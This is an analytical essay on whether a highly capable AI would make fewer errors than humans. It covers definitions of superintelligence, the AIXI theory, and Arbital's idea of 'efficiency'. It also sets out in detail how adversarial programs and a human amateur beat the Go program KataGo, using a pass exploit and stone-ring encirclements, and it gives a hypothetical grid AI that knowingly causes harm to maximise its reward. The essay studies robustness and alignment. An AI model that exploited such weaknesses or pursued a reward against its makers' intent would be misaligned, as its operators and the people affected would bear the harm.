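# Would a sufficiently capable AI be better than humans at nearly all tasks, and what would follow?

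## The claim and what counts as an error

Many people think a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) would make fewer mistakes than humans in almost every domain, misdiagnosing fewer patients, writing fewer faulty programs and misjudging fewer investments. Some conclude that people should trust it with more decisions. The strongest form of the claim is about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds even large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a much lower bar, since it only has to be roughly as able as a median person on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

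The question matters in practice because companies are trying to build superintelligence, and people already disagree about what to hand over to it. More than 71,000 people have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opposes a rush to build it. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash among the heads of AI companies over whether humanity should give up decisions to such systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) separated the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether people should let machines do more work, analysis and decision-making on their own. An AI's error rate is the share of its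 decisions (or of units of exposure, such as miles driven) that go wrong, and it bears most directly on the second question. Amodei objected to government by machine on grounds of legitimacy, and a person could share that objection while accepting that the machine would make fewer errors.

### Better than whom

The idea is much older than current AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, on the condition that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

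In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds "in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Bostrom's similar 2014 definition of an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

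Both definitions describe how much a mind can do, and neither mentions mistakes, so it is an inference that such a mind would make fewer errors. The inference usually holds when the tasks stay the same, but it can fail because more capable agents often take on harder work. For example, a surgeon who accepts the most dangerous operations may lose more patients than a less able colleague who declines them.

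Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence much more strictly than Bostrom did. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish at least ten times sooner. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, which the AI would have to beat in a year or less. The experts may use only the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Without that restriction, they could win any contest by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

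Most definitions in use require much less. *From AGI to ASI* places human-level AI at the level of the median person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's survey of such definitions, describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which excludes tasks nobody pays for. According to METR, a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 begins with systems that match unskilled humans. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives its higher levels as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, followed by a system that outperforms everyone.

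The word "skilled" in that scale can greatly raise the standard for an AI. Genewein and colleagues treat "median human" and "50th percentile of skilled adults" as about the same level, which may be right for everyday reasoning. But the two levels are far apart for translating Finnish into Japanese, because the median person cannot do it at all and the median skilled adult is a working translator. An AI could beat nearly everyone alive at that task and still make more errors than any professional.

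Comparing AI with the best expert in each field also makes the claim broader. The best cardiologist is not also the best tax lawyer. Keep the Future Human points out that no human performs at top expert level across all cognitive tasks, and that only a large collection of experts has that kind of intelligence. An AI that only equalled the best human in each field would therefore have a range that no person has.

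Organisations are harder to classify. Bostrom denied in 1998 that a company or the scientific community could be a superintelligence, since neither is an intellect and both do badly at things any person can do, such as holding a conversation in real time. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the theory of advanced AI, also excludes companies, but because outsiders can often see a company's mistake for years before the company corrects it. When the claim is about error, though, an organisation is often the right comparison. A hospital has pharmacists who question strange doses and senior doctors who reread the notes, so an AI that errs less than one doctor may still err more than the hospital.

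The comparison also depends on whether the people use AI themselves. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a "moving target", because people with better tools perform better. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American physicians to write management plans for patients whose doctors needed a specialist's advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to the chatbot GPT-5.4, and two with any tool the physician liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who had it still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good advice that the chatbot had given them. If they had included all of that advice, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the chatbot's own. Whether the AI was better than a doctor in this study depended on how well the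 doctor used AI.

Genewein and colleagues consider a definition based on this point, under which an AI counts as superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They reject it, partly because it could raise the standard much further.

Published test results often leave the comparison with humans vague. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 of them give any human baseline. Only one states how much time the human annotators had, and only one other gives their screen resolution. When a model scores "above human level" on such a test, readers may be unable to find out which humans it was compared with or how much effort those people made.

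### Four meanings of "better"

Even with the comparison group fixed, "better" can mean at least four things. The AI might have higher average accuracy. It might be better on every single task. It might make no error whose direction a human could systematically predict, which Arbital calls "efficiency" relative to humans. Or it might do less total harm, which depends on how often it errs and on severity, the harm each error does.

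Two imaginary doctors show how far these can come apart. Each sees 900 routine patients and 100 patients with heart trouble.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with 900 routine patients | 40, all minor | 7, all minor |
| Errors with 100 heart patients | 0 | 3, all fatal |
| Overall error rate | 4% | 1% |

Doctor B is more accurate on average, at 99% to Doctor A's 96%, but is not better on every task, because Doctor A makes no errors with heart patients. B makes 33 fewer minor errors than A but causes three more deaths, so B does more total harm if one death counts for more than 11 minor errors. Almost everyone would give a death more weight than that, and so would prefer A.

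Whether errors are predictable is a separate question from how much harm they do. Suppose B's three deaths were young women with chest pain whom B sent home as anxious. A nurse who has noticed the habit can predict the next such error. Suppose instead that the three cases had nothing in common and that each would have baffled anyone. Nobody could have predicted how B would go wrong, so B would pass the test of making no predictable error, even though three patients still died.

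A lower error rate on every task does not establish who is better either. If Doctor A had made five minor errors with heart patients, Doctor B would have the lower error rate in both groups but would still have caused three deaths, while Doctor A would have caused none.

Wu and colleagues built their medical benchmark to measure this difference between accuracy and harm. For each of 100 cases, physicians rated many possible actions on how appropriate each was and how much harm could result from getting it wrong. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was. Individual AI models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that safety depends on "the frequency, severity, and types of harmful errors".

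Wu and colleagues' results also show that an AI's error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the AI failed to recommend something the patient needed, such as an important test. Counting only harmful recommendations would have missed most of the severe errors and given a perfect score to an adviser who never recommended anything. When Wu and colleagues scored such an adviser, they found that doing nothing carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested.

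Omissions are hard to count, though. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when the AI's answer had implied the action without stating it. Wu and colleagues concede that some of these "errors" would do damage only if a doctor followed the plan blindly, as if it were complete. An answer with such omissions can therefore still be a good second opinion, even if it would be a poor consultation.

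### Three kinds of failure

An error rate also doesn't show why the errors happen, which matters because greater ability removes some causes more readily than others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides harms from AI partly by what the system knew. A mistake is harm that the AI causes without realising it, while misalignment is harm that it knowingly causes against its developer's intent. The paper treats misuse, where a person tells the AI to do harm, as a separate problem. In its example of a mistake, an AI running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a power cut.

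That one power cut could have three quite different explanations.

Perhaps the maintenance records showed that the line was worn, and the AI failed to connect them with the load it was about to send. This error is due to a lack of skill, because a more capable system would have used the records.

Perhaps the line had a hidden flaw that no inspection or sensor could have revealed in time. Failing to predict the fault would then be an irreducible error, which even a very able predictor would make because the necessary information is unavailable. A very capable AI could still estimate the odds of a failure and keep some capacity in reserve, but it could not know which line would fail. Genewein and colleagues stress that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". In practice, irreducible error is hard to distinguish from lack of skill. An error that looks irreducible to people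 today may be avoidable for a more capable system, which might detect the flaw from small changes in voltage that no engineer had thought to examine.

Or perhaps the AI knew that the line would burn out and overloaded it anyway, because its training had rewarded it for the amount of electricity delivered that month. The AI then made no error by the standard of its own goal, but it was misaligned, meaning that its goal differed from the one its makers or users intended. An AI that makes no predictable error could be misaligned too, since Arbital judges an agent's choice of strategy by the agent's own preferences. Such an AI could choose flawlessly by that standard and still do great damage by everyone else's.

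People disagree about the claim in large part because they have different failures in mind. Those who argue that AI will overtake humans at nearly every task, citing advantages such as speed and exact copying, are talking about errors from lack of skill. So are those who reply that AI will stay far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Others object that irreducible error leaves little headroom between human performance and the best possible performance on many tasks. Some argue that a superintelligence would make no error a human could predict, but it could still make many irreducible errors of kinds people couldn't foresee. People who worry about misalignment fear that an AI might pursue the wrong goal, however skilled it is. Others warn that a system that makes few errors can still cause a rare disaster. Their concern is how severe an error is, whether it comes from lack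 of skill, irreducible error or the wrong goal.

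## The case that AI could surpass humans at nearly every task

People who expect AI to overtake humans almost everywhere do not all welcome the prospect. One of the bluntest statements of the case is MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many AI systems work together. With Sotala's analysis of human expertise added, the argument goes like this:

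1. Evolution built the human brain under limits of size, energy, speed and history. Those limits have nothing to do with how well a mind could possibly perform, so human performance is unlikely to be the maximum.
2. Computers escape most of those limits, and their advantages grow with computing power.
3. Human expertise consists mainly of recognising patterns and simulating what will happen next, and machines can do both.
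4. When people have automated a mental task in the past, machines have generally gone on to do it far better than any human.
5. So a sufficiently capable AI would outperform humans at nearly every task.

The premises have good evidence behind them, but the conclusion claims more than they establish.

### The limits of the brain

Sotala lists several constraints on human intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits brain size. Brain cells use a lot of energy, and signals between them are slow. As the number of neurons grows, the wiring that connects them takes up a larger share of the brain and leaves less room for computation. The ion channels that let neurons fire are somewhat unreliable.

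MIRI adds that humans are a young species, so evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for a general intelligence. Evolution was also constrained by the existing body. A bigger brain would have required a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright, whereas an engineer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

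A larger or faster mind would not necessarily perform better, since extra intelligence might stop helping at some point. Sotala argues that it would be a strange coincidence if that point were exactly the level humans happened to reach. He also allows that the returns may have been diminishing all along but were still large enough for evolution to keep favouring greater intelligence. In that case, a machine could surpass humans but gain less from each further improvement. However, the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so at least once, a modest increase in size, along with changes in organisation, produced an enormous gain in ability.

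Even among very able people, those with more ability tend to achieve more. Sotala cites a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans, which compared people within the top 1% of ability. About 1% of the general population earns a doctorate, but 20% of the lowest quarter of this group did, and 32% of the highest quarter. For patents, the figures were 1%, 3.8% and 7.5%, and they reached 19% in a separate group of people with one-in-10,000 ability. If the top 1% were close to a ceiling, such differences should be small. But patents go to whoever is first, so a slight edge in ability could produce a large difference in patents. The figures are therefore better evidence that more ability keeps helping people than of how far ability could rise beyond theirs.

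### What computers have that brains lack

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence. It is fairly easy to match each advantage to the human errors it would reduce, although they do not do this themselves.

| Digital advantage | Human error it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output: current language models can take in several books in seconds | Missing a fact in material that nobody had time to read, such as an old allergy note in a long hospital record |
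| Faster processing: more computing power can speed up one line of reasoning or run many at once | Deciding in haste, or giving an answer without checking it |
| Larger memory | Forgetting a fact, or losing track of one factor while thinking about another |
| Independence from particular hardware: a system can move to another computer | Declining with age or illness, and losing a skill when the expert retires or dies |
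| Exact copying, including everything the system has learned | Leaving a hard case to a weaker or exhausted colleague because the best person is busy |
| Shared experience: many copies can learn from what one of them did | Repeating a mistake that someone in another hospital has already made and learned from |

All six advantages grow as computing becomes cheaper and more plentiful. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about three. Together, these make effective computing power grow about elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, although nobody knows whether the trends will last that long. People also benefit from faster computers,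 but they can still read the results only at human speed.

The errors in the table come from shortages of time, attention, memory or skilled staff. Removing those shortages would prevent a great many mistakes, but not irreducible errors. Genewein and colleagues list limits from physics and logic that would bind even a superintelligence. Copying can also spread errors, since every copy will have the original's flaws. Some lessons may be hard to share, because a record of someone else's decisions does not always show what would have happened if that person had acted differently.

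AI's ability to take in far more information than people can might even be a handicap. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people can think about far more than they can say or take in, and that this bottleneck forces them to form deep, simplified models of the world and of each other. A machine without this bottleneck may never need such models, and so may not learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on human abstractions at least in part, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

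### The theoretical upper bound

These advantages suggest that machines could beat humans, but not by how much. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of Genewein's co-authors, had earlier tried to define the upper limit of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing.

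One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. Even a perfect player will be wrong half the time, so their measure does not expect a perfect agent to be free of error. It asks how much reward the agent can expect to collect, added up over every environment that a computer program could describe:

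$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here Υ(π) is the score of an agent π, and E is the set of all those environments, each of which gives a total reward of at most 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is that environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a K of 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one with a K of 20. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as people do when they continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

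AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had worked out earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then calculates how much reward each possible course of action would bring in each environment, and takes the action with the highest expected total. As new observations arrive, it updates the weights and repeats the process. According to Genewein and colleagues, its method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, makes the fewest mistakes of any method on average over all computable environments. No other theoretical result comes as close to the claim that a sufficiently capable AI would make fewer mistakes than humans in every domain.

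But an agent that is best on average can still lose badly in a particular case. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live, but saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew.

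The average also depends on the choice of programming language, or more exactly the "reference machine" that runs the program, because the length of the shortest program varies with it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI gets the maximum score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable machines. But even 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Some such choice is unavoidable because, under the no-free-lunch theorem, an average that weighted all possible problems equally would give every learner the same score.

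Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Even if one could, working out all the possible futures would be infeasible. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure "only a theoretical definition", unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Researchers have designed algorithms that approach AIXI as computing power increases, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources to improve at a steady rate.

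The theory also doesn't rank real systems on the tasks people care about. Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a given set of tests, and that AIXI is only guaranteed to win eventually as the set becomes broader. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. It scores very low on their measure, below a simple program that just records which actions have led to rewards, because chess is one complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. By the same reasoning, an AI could raise its score considerably without getting any better at law or surgery.

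AIXI therefore gives some support to the idea that the scale extends beyond humans, since no human could score higher than AIXI. The theory does not show how far beyond humans a real machine could go, which is an engineering question.

### What human experts do, and whether machines could do it better

Sotala takes a more practical approach, starting with what makes people good at their jobs. Experts usually recognise the kind of situation they are in, so they know what to expect and do without comparing all their options. In one of his examples, a fire lieutenant was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water did little, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered the crew out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later because the real fire was in the basement.

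Experts simulate unfamiliar situations in their heads. These simulations can usually handle only about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables, but Sotala expects that combining different kinds of model as flexibly as people do would take much more computing power than the models of his time used.

A modest improvement in simulation might make a large difference. In a forecasting tournament that Sotala discusses, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Many of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else.

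Machines may also find patterns where people see none, much as meteorologists did in weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until they developed better theories. Machines could also practice more than people can. Chess players improve by predicting a grandmaster's next move and then studying why they were wrong, but this is tiring, so they can do only so much of it. An AI with enough computing power could apply this method to everything it observed.

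The weak point in this argument is feedback, which Sotala considers essential to expertise. He cites research in which experienced weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while experienced psychiatrists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly, partly because they often get little useful feedback. An intelligence analyst, for example, may never find out whether a judgment was correct.

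Human performance in these professions is poor, so it should be easier for an AI to beat. But the same lack of feedback would make it hard for an AI to learn, and hard for anyone to show that the AI was better. Sotala replies that an AI could learn a great deal about people from the enormous record of human interaction online. That would help it predict what a judge will decide, but would help much less in learning whether the decision was right, because the record seldom includes that information.

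Sotala concludes that AI has a reasonable chance of substantially outperforming humans in "many domains", which is a weaker claim than "nearly every task". He cautiously suggested that AI might eventually become superhuman at mathematics, and AI systems have since proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

### From "many tasks" to "nearly every task"

MIRI tries to close this gap with the history of automation. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of how humans play and became far better than any human in three days. MIRI says AI also spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in predicting protein structures.

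Go is an unusually favourable example of AI surpassing humans because its rules are exact, so a program can play itself millions of times and find out immediately who won. Sotala makes the same point about chess and Go, and contrasts them with social interaction, where an AI's practice is only as realistic as its existing understanding of people. Engineers tend to automate tasks with clear goals and quick feedback first, so past successes are a biased sample of all tasks. Progress in Go was also unusually fast, whereas chess programs took decades to go from amateur play to beating the world champion. Slow progress can still end far above human level, but it weakens the idea that success at one task will soon lead to success at the rest.

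The argument from biology has a different gap, because even if a better brain than ours is possible, it may not be better at nearly every task. A careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so a better brain could not play it any better. We can't work out how many important tasks are like this from biological limits on the brain, such as the size of the birth canal.

An AI could also outperform humans on average and still do worse at many tasks, just as Doctor B was more accurate than Doctor A overall but less accurate with heart patients.

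The argument is much stronger if it starts from an AI that can already do everything the smartest humans can. MIRI says there is no reason to expect such a system to lose its advantages in speed and memory at that point. This seems right. If an AI matched the best tax lawyer and could also read every relevant case and check its answer a hundred times, it would probably make fewer errors than the lawyer. The same would apply to any task where more reading or checking helps, which covers a large share of skilled mental work. It remains uncertain whether AI will match humans at every task in the first place. MIRI expects weaker AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", and its prediction that AIs will be well outside the human range applies only to strong ones.

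The case makes it likely that AI can surpass humans at a great many tasks. The stronger claim, that it can do so at nearly all tasks, also assumes that AI will become able to learn whatever humans can learn, including skills for which good feedback is scarce.

### What experts expect

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey run in April and May 2026, asked a panel about something close to that premise. Its definition of AGI was much more demanding than most definitions of human-level AI. The system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would also have to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

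The survey asked how likely such a system was to appear, and when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that it existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because these dates assume that the system appears, the experts' forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% times 50%), though combining medians in this way is rough.

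Even a system that met this definition could fall short of the claim. It could be worse than humans at a tenth of the non-physical tasks in every occupation, and at all physical work. It would not have to beat the best professionals, and the definition does not cover how harmful its errors could be. The cost limit, however, makes the definition stricter in one respect, since an AI that could do all the work might still be too expensive to count.

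The dates may also be too late. The same panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it more. That is a reason to think the milestone could come well before 2050. But 18 months is a short record, and rapid progress on tasks with plenty of feedback may be a poor guide to when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

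## The argument that a superintelligence would make no error a human could predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks an AI that had already surpassed humans could still make plenty of mistakes, but none that a human could predict. Arbital calls this property efficiency, and the term covers an agent's strategies as well as its estimates. A strategy is efficient relative to you if you can't think of a plan that would serve the agent's goals better.

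*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the argument with very advanced aliens who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their answer will be wrong, since nobody can count the atoms exactly. But it would be odd for a human to predict that they will guess about 10% too low because they forgot how light hydrogen is. The aliens can think of that too, and will already have corrected for it.

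The same reasoning applies to plans. One example on Arbital is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone predicts that it will follow a certain plan, and you can think of another that would make more paperclips, you have reason to doubt the prediction. If the AI follows the first plan anyway, you have probably misjudged one of the two plans. When the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, amateurs likewise look for what they have missed.

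An opponent who is only moderately stronger than you does not warrant this deference. You will usually lose, but you will still correctly spot some of their blunders. The property is also relative, since Carlsen is efficient compared with most people but not compared with the chess program Stockfish.

### The comparison with markets

The closest existing example is the price of a heavily traded share. Arbital holds that nobody can reliably predict 10% monthly changes in the share prices of America's largest companies. Anyone who knew a share was about to rise would buy it, and the buying would push up the price until no profit was left. Prices still turn out to be wrong, sometimes by a lot, but hardly anyone can say beforehand in which direction. There are exceptions. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions friends of Yudkowsky and Soares who made good money by foreseeing how COVID lockdowns would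 affect the market.

Markets show that a system can be fallible and still very hard to outguess. But markets are hard to outguess because traders earn money by finding predictable errors, and their trades remove those errors. An error can last for years where people can't easily bet against it. For example, many people may think the houses in a town are overpriced, but they have no simple way to profit from a fall, so the prices stay high. An AI has no crowd of traders correcting it, so it would have to find its own predictable errors or rely on its makers to find them.

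### A short proof and its gaps

A comment on Arbital's page tries to prove that any superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. A superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting its own errors.

Suppose a human could predict that a superintelligence will estimate something 10% too low. The second premise implies that the superintelligence could predict this too. The first implies that it would then have raised its estimate, so the error could not exist. The same argument applies to any other error a human could predict.

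The proof works only if the second premise is very strong. A superintelligence far exceeds humans at virtually all tasks, which leaves room for exceptions, and predicting its own errors could easily be one of them. Whatever flaw causes an error may also hide it. Being better at this task on average is not enough either. Suppose an AI foresees 990 of its next 1,000 errors and a nurse foresees five. If one of the nurse's five is among the ten the AI missed, a human has predicted an error that the AI will make. To rule this out, the premise has to be that the AI foresees every error any human can foresee, which is almost the conclusion.

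The first premise has a gap too, because someone can know that a bias exists without knowing its direction. If you know that your bathroom scales are wrong by two kilograms but not whether they read heavy or light, you can't correct the reading. A friend who knows that they read heavy can predict your error. Even full knowledge of a weakness in a skill may not remove it, as when a tennis player knows that her backhand is poor and still loses points on it.

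Humans may also have private information. A patient who lied to an AI doctor about drinking can predict that the AI will underestimate the risk of liver disease. Arbital requires an efficient agent to have a model of the world at least as accurate as any human's, but a good model can't supply a fact that someone has hidden. The claim could be limited to errors that people could predict from information the AI also has. That would make it more plausible but weaker, since people often know things about their lives and workplaces that they have never told a computer.

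The argument's hardest gap to repair concerns opponents. Someone with a copy of an AI can test it millions of times, note where it fails, and then create that situation. Even an AI that is excellent at predicting its errors in ordinary use might not have found this one. Researchers have done this to a program that plays Go far better than any human.

### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, searches through possible continuations with the help of a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It learned mainly by playing against itself.

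Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, which could not learn from their defeats, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The program could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's internals and could make only legal moves.

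The team's first successful trick, published in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), exploited the way a game of Go ends. Play stops when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left a few such stones on the board, got KataGo to pass before removing them, then passed as well and won on points. This beat KataGo in more than 99% of games when KataGo did no searching. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

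The researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a much deeper flaw. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, slowly surrounded the ring, and captured it. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. With 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet without the patch it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

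The attacker was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, Pelrine played moves in the corners to distract KataGo while the encirclement grew, and thought a human would have found the plan "easy to spot".

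David Wu, who created KataGo, offered a likely explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). To judge whether a group is safe, the network needs a count of the empty points around it. It may get this by passing a running count from each stone to its neighbours. That works when the group forms a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the count can keep circulating and include the same points two or three times, so the group looks much safer than it is. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on KataGo to learn a better method. The attacker created one in nearly every game.

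Anyone who knows about the flaw can predict that KataGo will misjudge such a ring, and in which direction. KataGo was therefore not efficient relative to amateurs, although it was far better than them at Go. Superhuman skill at Go does not imply efficiency, contrary to a remark in the discussion on Arbital's page that an AI that isn't efficient at chess must be unable to play it at a superhuman level.

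It is also hard to tell from experience whether a system is efficient. People had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness. The researchers nearly missed the second one. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's account of the work, Adam Gleave recalled that they had considered cancelling the training run a few days before it began to succeed.

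### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped beating the improved program. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 steps of search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, training new attackers against each. The first was later versions of KataGo that had been trained on many more ring positions. The second was a copy of KataGo put through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo was trained to resist them. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, to see whether KataGo's usual type of network was the cause.

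| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More practice on such positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
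| Same program | Ring, by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games in the table won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that the December 2023 version's losses to the new ring attack also fell, to 27%, when it searched 65,536 steps. But none of the three defences stopped every new attack, and some attacks needed little computing power. The attacker that induced KataGo to give away stones needed only 6% as much as KataGo's training.

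Most of the new attacks still used rings, with differences that barely matter to a human. The defended programs apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. The vision transformer's defeat also suggests that David Wu's explanation is incomplete, because a vision transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises against itself seldom faces traps it doesn't understand.

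They did find that learning to resist any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They think a program might become fully robust if researchers could find a wide enough variety of attacks with less computing power, or if the program could keep learning while opponents were probing it. The newest version of KataGo they attacked was from May 2024, so their results don't establish how vulnerable it is today.

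In ordinary play, KataGo remains far ahead of humans. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report on the match, describes his strategy of avoiding fights and protecting that lead. KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

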